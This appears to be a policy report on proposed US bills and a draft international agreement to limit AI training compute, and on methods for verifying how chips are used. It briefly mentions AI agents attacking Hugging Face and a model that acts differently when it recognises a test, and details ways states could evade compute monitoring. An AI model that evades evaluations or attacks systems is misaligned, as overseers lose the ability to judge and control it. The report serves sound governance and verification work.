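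Most of these conditions have little to do with dangerous models. Congress could fully agree on AI safety and still leave the moratorium in place because it disagreed about subsidies. The safety condition is also modest. It concerns products before release, so Congress could fully meet it while still allowing companies to build any model for internal use.

The bill would prevent companies from simply building abroad with American chips. It would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Very few countries, if any, would meet that test now.

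### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector could enforce the data centre bill's power condition without examining a model. Grid connections, building plans and satellite images would reveal most sites above 20 megawatts, and an inspector could check the racks and cooling during a visit. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy inspect sites, issue subpoenas, demand written answers and make future permits depend on compliance. It sets no fine or prison term for violations, so a company that needed no further permits might have little to fear unless a court ordered it to stop.

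The condition about AI "at scale" is harder to enforce because an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing and how much of it counted as "scale", which the bill does not define. It is also unclear whether two distant sites joined by a fibre-optic cable are "connected". However, the condition also applies to smaller sites, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the restrictions by building many 19-megawatt centres.

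Under S.5493, an inspector would need to run the model, with enough time and expertise to draw out its abilities. To check for the research trait, the inspector would also need access to the company's records, because the trait concerns how much faster the staff work. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data for its estimate. To show that a model helps people design weapons, testers might compare volunteers with and without access to it, and would have to keep the results secret. A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test could pass all of these checks.

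### Harmless activity that the bills would stop

The data centre bill would stop a national laboratory from building a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, or a company from building a cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in coolant, if the facility needed more than 20 megawatts. It might also stop an existing data centre from installing equipment that uses less water, because it forbids upgrades without distinguishing between them. Fist and colleagues mention broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned policy that a political backlash against AI could produce. That criticism is fair if the bill is judged as a safety measure, although its conditions show that Sanders also had jobs, utility bills and pollution in mind.

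S.5493 would not cover weather supercomputers but could cover much smaller projects. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists discard bad drugs, but could also help someone choose a weapon. A program that finds security holes for a bank may be able to exploit them. Under a literal reading, a poker program that bluffs has the trait of deceiving humans. The law could exempt such tools, or require that a trait reach a dangerous level, but developers of more dangerous systems could try to use any exemption by describing their systems in the same terms.

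### Dangerous activity that the bills would miss

The data centre bill does not restrict computers that are already running. A company with 100,000 H100s in an existing centre could complete about nine training runs of 10^26 operations a year throughout the moratorium, and could do more with the same chips each year as training methods improved. The moratorium would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the hardware it was using. It would slow the growth of computing power, but this would do little to reduce the danger unless dangerous models need much larger clusters than today's.

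The trait ban covers existing computers, but it applies only to systems that have a banned trait. Researchers could therefore publish a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute without breaking the ban, provided they had not built or used a banned system to find it. The ban would also miss abilities that no tester had thought to look for.

Neither bill would stop developers in other countries, although the March bill would cut many of them off from American chips. S.5493 would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar argued in the WYSO interview that domestic rules would also slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. This is plausible while they are behind and depend on American models, but a pause would give them time to catch up by other means, and after that American law alone could not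 slow them. Casar and Sanders both compare the problem to nuclear arms control during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that neither would have adopted alone.

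## A draft international agreement that limits training compute

A country that bans dangerous AI at home still has to worry about developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement would therefore cover as many countries as possible, under American and Chinese leadership. The proposal comes from a research group, and one of its four authors is Barnett, whose arguments for stopping before training appear above.

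Article I forbids members from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that capability, so the working rules limit the number of operations in a training run and the number of chips in a cluster. Unauthorised development that exceeds these limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Unlike investigators under the Biological Weapons Convention, enforcers would not have to prove what the developer intended.

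### Limits on new and existing models

The rules depend on the size of the run and on whether the model already exists.

| Operations in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

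By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Many have published weights, so no agreement could stop people from running them. The draft instead limits further training, to keep people from turning an old model into a much more capable one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit for a new model. Under the agreement, anyone with a copy could still run it, but could use at most 10^23 operations to train it further, or 2.5% of the original amount.

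The definitions set a limit for each run but do not clearly state whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model 100 times, using just under 10^22 operations each time, and perform almost 10^24 in total without reporting any of it. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring developers to count all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

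A developer planning a run that needs approval would first give an international technical body access to the code and data, and an estimate of how many operations the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized translation model would therefore need American and Chinese consent. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

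The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt training run could exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, but the United States and China could each veto the exemption.

### How long 16 chips would take

Members would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors and technical devices would monitor how the chips were used. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but a small company might have to move its chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

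Clusters of up to 16 could stay outside because they are slow. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, 16 chips perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that speed they take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to perform 10^22 operations, and about five years to perform 10^24. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

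| H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 4 × 10^24 operations (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, and achieves 50% of peak speed. Sixteen chips then reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Because the halt could last decades, a patient group with about $500,000 to spend on chips, at 2025 prices, could break the training limit without owning a cluster it had to declare. The chip limit would give the authorities more time to notice such a group, but would not make its run impossible.

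A lower chip limit would leave less room for this but would be harder to enforce. Clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those below 100 may be quite hard to find. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rule by accident, though the draft's commentary says the limit might still have to fall to eight. Developers might also train one model across many small sites, each within the limit, and better methods of doing so would make the rule less effective.

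### Why the limit weakens

As training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the rates that Barnett cites, then after three years 10^24 operations would buy what

3 × 3 × 3 × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25

operations buy today. That is well above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold, the limit would allow the equivalent of 6 × 10^25 after a single year.

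Matching DeepSeek-R1 with a quarter of the compute would take about 15 months of progress at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, so a developer using today's methods could probably train an equally capable one within the limit.

Algorithmic progress also weakens the limit on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two and a half years from now one H100 could do what takes 16 today. Enforcers would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

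To slow this progress, the draft would restrict research into more efficient training. It would also let the technical body test new models and lower the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Since a fixed limit weakens as training becomes more efficient, a deadlock would favour whichever country wanted more capable models. If the limits instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop the reduction, a deadlock would favour the country that wanted stricter limits.

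Another weakness is that limits on training don't stop users from getting more out of existing models, which they can often do by writing better prompts or letting the models reason for longer. Scher and colleagues could accept this because it wasn't obvious that running the models of August 2025 would do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement looks doubtful after METR's finding that AI's help with research has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would probably also need to monitor how people run models, as Barnett recommends for dangerous ones, and this is more intrusive than limiting training.

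Negotiations might make the problem worse. Any model created before the agreement took effect would count as existing, so developers would have good reason to finish their largest runs first. Governments might also stockpile chips in advance, as Barnett warns, to hide some capacity from inspectors.

### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Models of similar scale can behave very differently, as OpenAI's prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol did in the attack on Hugging Face. A large weather-prediction model may be harmless, while a smaller model trained on pathogen data may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and describe their numbers as guesses.

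The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but inspectors cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They can calculate how much compute a planned run will use. Once the run has started, the number of chips and the time elapsed limit how much compute it can have used. Running at full speed, 1,000 H100s need almost 12 days to reach the limit of 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or about six days in 8-bit. An inspector who knows that a run uses 1,000 H100s can therefore be sure on the fifth day that it is still below the limit, without knowing anything about the model.

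Earlier treaties also used numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of them, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a limit on training compute needs much more frequent revision than a limit on ships or bombs, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, while a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was in 1974.

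Compute is easy to measure, which is a strong reason to use it to decide which training runs inspectors should examine, but a weaker reason to ban every run above a certain size, since some of those runs would produce safe models. Such a ban makes sense only if missing one dangerous model would be far worse than losing many useful ones. Scher and colleagues believe it would be, because they think superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction.

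### The costs

Scher and colleagues concede that, besides giving up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and that the halt would be expensive for the industry and financial markets. They also concede that inspections could leak commercial or military secrets, and that a government could abuse some of the agreement's tools, such as centralised chips and records of what AI researchers are doing. On government abuse, they answer that the current path carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence if it obeyed its makers.

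Their case for accepting these costs starts from the claim that many experts think AI has about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. This shows that the fear is common in the field, although most respondents gave a lower figure and none had a reliable way to measure the risk.

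Even if the risk is 10%, the agreement's benefit is only the part of that risk it would remove, minus any danger it added. A halt that collapsed after a few years might achieve little, and a war over enforcement could itself be a catastrophe. The proposed length of the halt makes both collapse and war more likely. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

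The draft could also be criticized as too lenient. It leaves the world's AI chips intact, so a country that broke away could quickly resume training. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but would also end most of the uses of AI that the agreement tries to preserve.

### Responses to a state that cheats or refuses

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the accused would have five days to give one. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complaint would go to the agreement's Executive Council, which could order extra monitoring, make the accused country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

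The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Read literally, the consensus rule would let either country block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its territory. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention because of its Security Council veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can block an inspection.

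Because of these vetoes, the agreement would depend heavily on what each superpower could learn and do by itself. Both would run their own intelligence operations. Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, that was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules. Except in an emergency, the member would first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project through hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to use no more force than necessary, state publicly what would make it stop, and not try to take territory or change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

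The presumption about intent makes this power very broad. An unauthorised run above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so training a translation model with 2 × 10^24 operations could in principle justify an attack. The weakness of compute as a measure of danger therefore matters most here. The proportionality requirement should prevent such an attack, but the attacker would be the first to judge what is proportionate, and the council would review that judgement only later and by consensus.

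A country that never joined the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify striking first, but the country under attack would probably reject that argument.

The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, stronger states attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that sanctions were not enough to stop it. These cases offer little guidance on how the United States could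 stop China, or vice versa, without risking nuclear war.

Barnett recognises that leaders may be unwilling to threaten force, but expects that anyone worried enough to restrain their own country's AI would also be worried enough to act against other countries. This is plausible for the leaders who sign the agreement, but their successors might not share the fear. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, ended after 30 years under a president who wanted the defences it banned.

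The draft would also deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, to encourage them to join. This threat is credible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory, which makes Taiwanese membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules and accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for nuclear material.

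A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Even then, other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A superpower that had decided to leave would have little reason to give up or disable this hardware first. The commentary discusses switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but the draft does not require them.

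### The American and Chinese positions

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has publicly backed a limit on training compute. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held the first round in September.

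At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the wider talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

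The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

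On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would take place. At the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position is hard to reconcile with an international body that can stop American training runs.

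American chip policy could help or hinder a later agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Fewer exports leave fewer chips for inspectors to find later. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have a second supply chain to monitor, and threatening to withhold chips will be much less effective.

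MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the talks well short of arms control. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. Scher and colleagues also start with small steps, but their path leads to limits on training. The two countries would make joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September resembles one of these early measures. Advance notice would be a much larger commitment because each government would have to reveal its developers' plans to its main rival, even though neither would yet have to stop a run.

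## Checking how chips are used without reading weights or code

To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors must find out how a developer has used its chips. The simplest way is to read the code the chips run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that this requires no new technology. But competitors would pay a great deal for a frontier model's code and weights, and rival governments might guard them as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Inspectors therefore need ways to check whether a training run was lawful without learning how to build the model.

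*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat has to get past only one check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

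Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle complete all four checks. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the layers that rely on people almost at once, but a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

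The RAND scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require finer checks, because 1,000 H100s could reach its limit of 10^24 operations in 29 days and owners would have to declare any cluster of more than 16.

### Watching from outside

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting secret training runs and data centres partly by how much access they require. National technical means, such as satellite imaging, require little or none. Satellite photographs can show a data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and infrared images can show its heat. Neither is likely to show whether the building contains AI chips, and analysts may struggle to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings.

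Power supply gives a better idea of scale. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, clusters need roughly this much:

| H100s | Power | American homes using the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,300 |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 6,400 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 130,000 |

A site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run, however many its owner has bought. But the supply does not show what the machines are computing, or whether they use AI chips. More than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI.

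A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power station, and both are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres might work if the rules covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. A government could probably hide 5,000 chips among its other computers, since about 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the draft agreement's limit in a month while drawing only 1.4 megawatts.

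A developer could also divide a large training run among many small sites. Using 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might cost 30% more than training in one place, which a government could afford. Outside observation will become less useful as hardware improves. Chip performance per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year, so in three years the same calculation will need a quarter of the power.

### Chip tracking and smuggling

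Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory, and every later owner would have to report where it was and who bought it next. This would require no new technology; in 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave shipment tracking its highest rating for technological readiness. The millions of chips already sold are much harder to trace, because nobody kept a central record of where they went.

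American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, have shown how such tracking can fail. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, he explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres and cloud providers. Huang said the diversion happened several sales later and that Nvidia had not knowingly taken part.

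Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public with past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Representative Brian Mast, who had heard Nvidia's general counsel testify the day before, compared its controls to those of a video game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

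The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre operator, shows how long an investigation can take. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that the U.S. Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments but that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

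A sales record shows who bought a chip, but someone has to visit the site to confirm that the chip is still there. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, for example, but that would not reveal where the earlier shipments had gone. An agreement could discourage sites from refusing inspections by treating a blocked inspection as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already work on a similar presumption.

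Smuggling before an agreement would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that investigators would normally use. If China joined, it would have to declare the smuggled chips on its territory, but other members would have little to check its list against. Even a thousand undeclared chips could be enough to break the draft agreement's training limit.

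Nvidia plans to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to reduce smuggling. Congress is also considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten chip export controls. Both efforts could leave a future inspectorate with fewer chips to look for. But Nvidia's software was designed for a company policing its customers, and a government that wanted to hide chips could put far more effort into defeating it.

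### Counting and sealing chips on site

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and compare a random sample of their serial numbers with the register. They can seal the equipment to show whether anyone has opened it, install cameras, and watch the exits so that nobody removes chips between visits. The START nuclear arms treaty provided for continuous monitoring of entrances and exits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that reveal tampering.

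All of this equipment exists, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates inspections and continuous monitoring as ready for use. They would show that the declared chips were still in place and that nobody had secretly added more, but not what the chips were computing. Governments might also refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities.

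If governments trusted no method of monitoring chips in use, they could disconnect the chips from power and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett describes this as a last resort. It would give strong assurance about the declared chips, but hospitals, companies and scientists would lose the use of them.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic. To train a large model, developers put a copy of it on each of many groups of chips. Each group processes its own examples and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to improve the answers. The groups then combine their gradients, update the weights and begin again. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this cycle took 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Sensors on the network cables would therefore record heavy traffic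 among thousands of chips every few seconds.

When chips serve users, a small group of them can answer a question without exchanging anything with other groups, so little except text passes in and out. The group's power use may also fluctuate recognisably, because the chips calculate intensively while processing the question but spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while generating the answer.

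Scher and Thiergart say that earlier experiments were effective at classifying chips' work from measurements like these, but they doubt the method would work against a state trying to hide what its chips were doing. For example, an operator might be able to make training look like inference by running it 20% more slowly, a delay that a government could easily tolerate. Baker and colleagues also think such classification is too coarse to complete any of the four checks by itself. Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one of the same size.

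Brief access to the code would make the method more reliable. An inspector would read the code for an approved job while recording the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, the inspector would compare new measurements with that record and ask to see the code again only if the two differed. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years, but they do not know how stable the patterns of power use and traffic would be. A developer would also still have to show someone its code from time to time, and that person might have to live on site and have limited contact with home.

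Reinforcement learning creates a problem that better sensors cannot solve, because most of the energy can go to inference, as it did for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. A classifier would be correct to label this work as inference. The work counts as training only because the developer later uses the model's answers to adjust the weights instead of sending them to customers, and a power meter cannot detect how the answers are used.

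### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also try to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the rest of the world. The idea depends on how much less data inference needs to move. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate the traffic for each group as follows, where a token is a short piece of text:

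- training: 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second
- inference: 40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes a second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic. Newer methods reduce this gap by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. If each change cuts traffic by a factor of 100, training needs only about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow training roughly a hundredfold while leaving enough capacity for text.

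Inspectors could check the network equipment with cameras and visits, without reading code. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could adopt the limits within a year using slightly modified equipment, but this is a proposal and their figures are only illustrative. Images and video would need more capacity than text. Loading the model at 125 kilobytes a second would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional access to a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours.

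In reinforcement learning, groups that generate answers send out only text, which the limit allows, but they need new weights whenever the developer updates the model. The slow connection would make these updates rare if inspectors also controlled what the operator loaded during the fast periods.

The connection limit also doesn't stop training inside a single group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s reach 10^22 operations in a little over two days, 10^24 in about seven and a half months and 10^25 in six years. Connection limits would therefore suit a rule against runs of 10^25 operations or more. The draft agreement's training limits are low enough that inspectors would have to use smaller groups or add another check.

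### Accounting for chip time

Another approach is to show that a developer had no chip time left for a forbidden run. Inspectors add up the hours that its declared work should have taken and compare them with the hours for which its chips were running. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the fictional Tarn Labs runs 1,000 sealed H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares work totalling 8 × 10^23 operations. The result depends on how efficiently the inspectors think Tarn could have used its chips:

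| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Operations possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All 720,000 | None | None |
| 40% | 556,000 | 164,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 444,000 | 276,000 | 5 × 10^23 |

If Tarn's software achieved 31%, the declared work took up nearly all of its chips' time. But a cautious inspector who assumed 50% would conclude that Tarn could have secretly retrained an existing model with five times as many operations as the draft agreement allows. If the inspector assumed 30%, a more efficient developer could hide a run. Baker and colleagues suggest studying what efficient developers achieve on similar work and helping less efficient ones reach that level so they do not set off false alarms.

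Power meters could reduce the uncertainty, because a busy chip usually draws more power than an idle one. But the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and its cooling. The weather also has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Precise estimates might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. One per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less accurate.

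Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between machines, could provide more detail. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only samples. These samples could contain parts of the weights, so a trusted machine would have to analyse them. Researchers have not yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps between individual chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some hardware.

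Power meters are ordinary equipment, but turning their readings into a reliable count of operations is still a research problem. If it worked, inspectors could show that a declared data centre could not have hidden a large training run. A small run could still fall within the margin of error, and as training became more efficient, a run of that size could produce a more capable model each year.

### Re-running samples on a trusted machine

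Accounting for chip time is useful only if the declared work is real. Inspectors could test this by repeating parts of it. If Tarn had declared a training run, the check could work like this:

1. During the run, Tarn saves regular checkpoints, along with the code, data and settings needed to get from each one to the next.
2. Tarn computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every file and gives the fingerprints to the inspectors. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single weight would change it completely, and nobody can work backwards from it to the file.
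3. Once they have the fingerprints, the inspectors choose some segments of the run at random.
4. Tarn loads the files for those segments into a computer that both sides trust.
5. The computer confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint that Tarn saved.
6. It reports only whether the segment passed or failed.

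So a machine handles Tarn's weights and code, although no inspector reads them. Tarn has to trust that the machine will not leak them, and the inspectors have to trust that Tarn has not rigged the result. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the site to satisfy both. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the computers. Tarn would control the area around them, block radio signals, check the result before it left, and make sure nobody walked out with a storage device.

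Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the machine re-runs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 60 gives a 95% chance of catching one. With 1,000 segments in a run of 10^24 operations, this would take 6% of the original computation, or about two weeks on 128 H100s. But if only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 6%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little computation and that the machine can apply to every segment.

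Even an honest developer may fail to reproduce its results exactly, because chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation. The machine checking the developer's records has to tolerate these differences but still reject false ones. In some experiments, the natural variation in training was small compared with the signs of cheating.

A developer might also invent a record that reproduces correctly even though the run never happened. Researchers have proposed several defences, such as requiring the developer to prove that it started from random weights and used its training data in a random order. The few experiments so far support some of these defences, but nobody has shown that the defences would stop every kind of forgery. Random ordering also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, because the data do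 not exist in advance.

If the method worked, a pass would be strong evidence that the declared run took place with the declared code and data, so the inspectors could trust the number of operations. The method would not detect runs the developer left out, so the inspectors would still need to count the chips and account for the chips' time.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on a small scale, but the shared site is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that re-running would take one to five years to develop. The biggest difficulty may be finding AI chips that the United States and China both believe contain no hidden weaknesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar data centre and simple monitoring devices at the sites under inspection. It concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on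 AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments had not begun this effort by early 2025, when little or no work was under way on most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues identify.

### Chips that report on themselves

Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data the chip used and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine encrypted information and run an agreed program on it without either seeing the other's data. This could perform some of the shared machine's functions without a separate building.

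Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would be precise enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore was not in Europe, though not to identify the building it was in. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place.

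Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built Confidential Computing into some of their chips or announced plans to. These features are weak against a government that physically holds the chip. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel component in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

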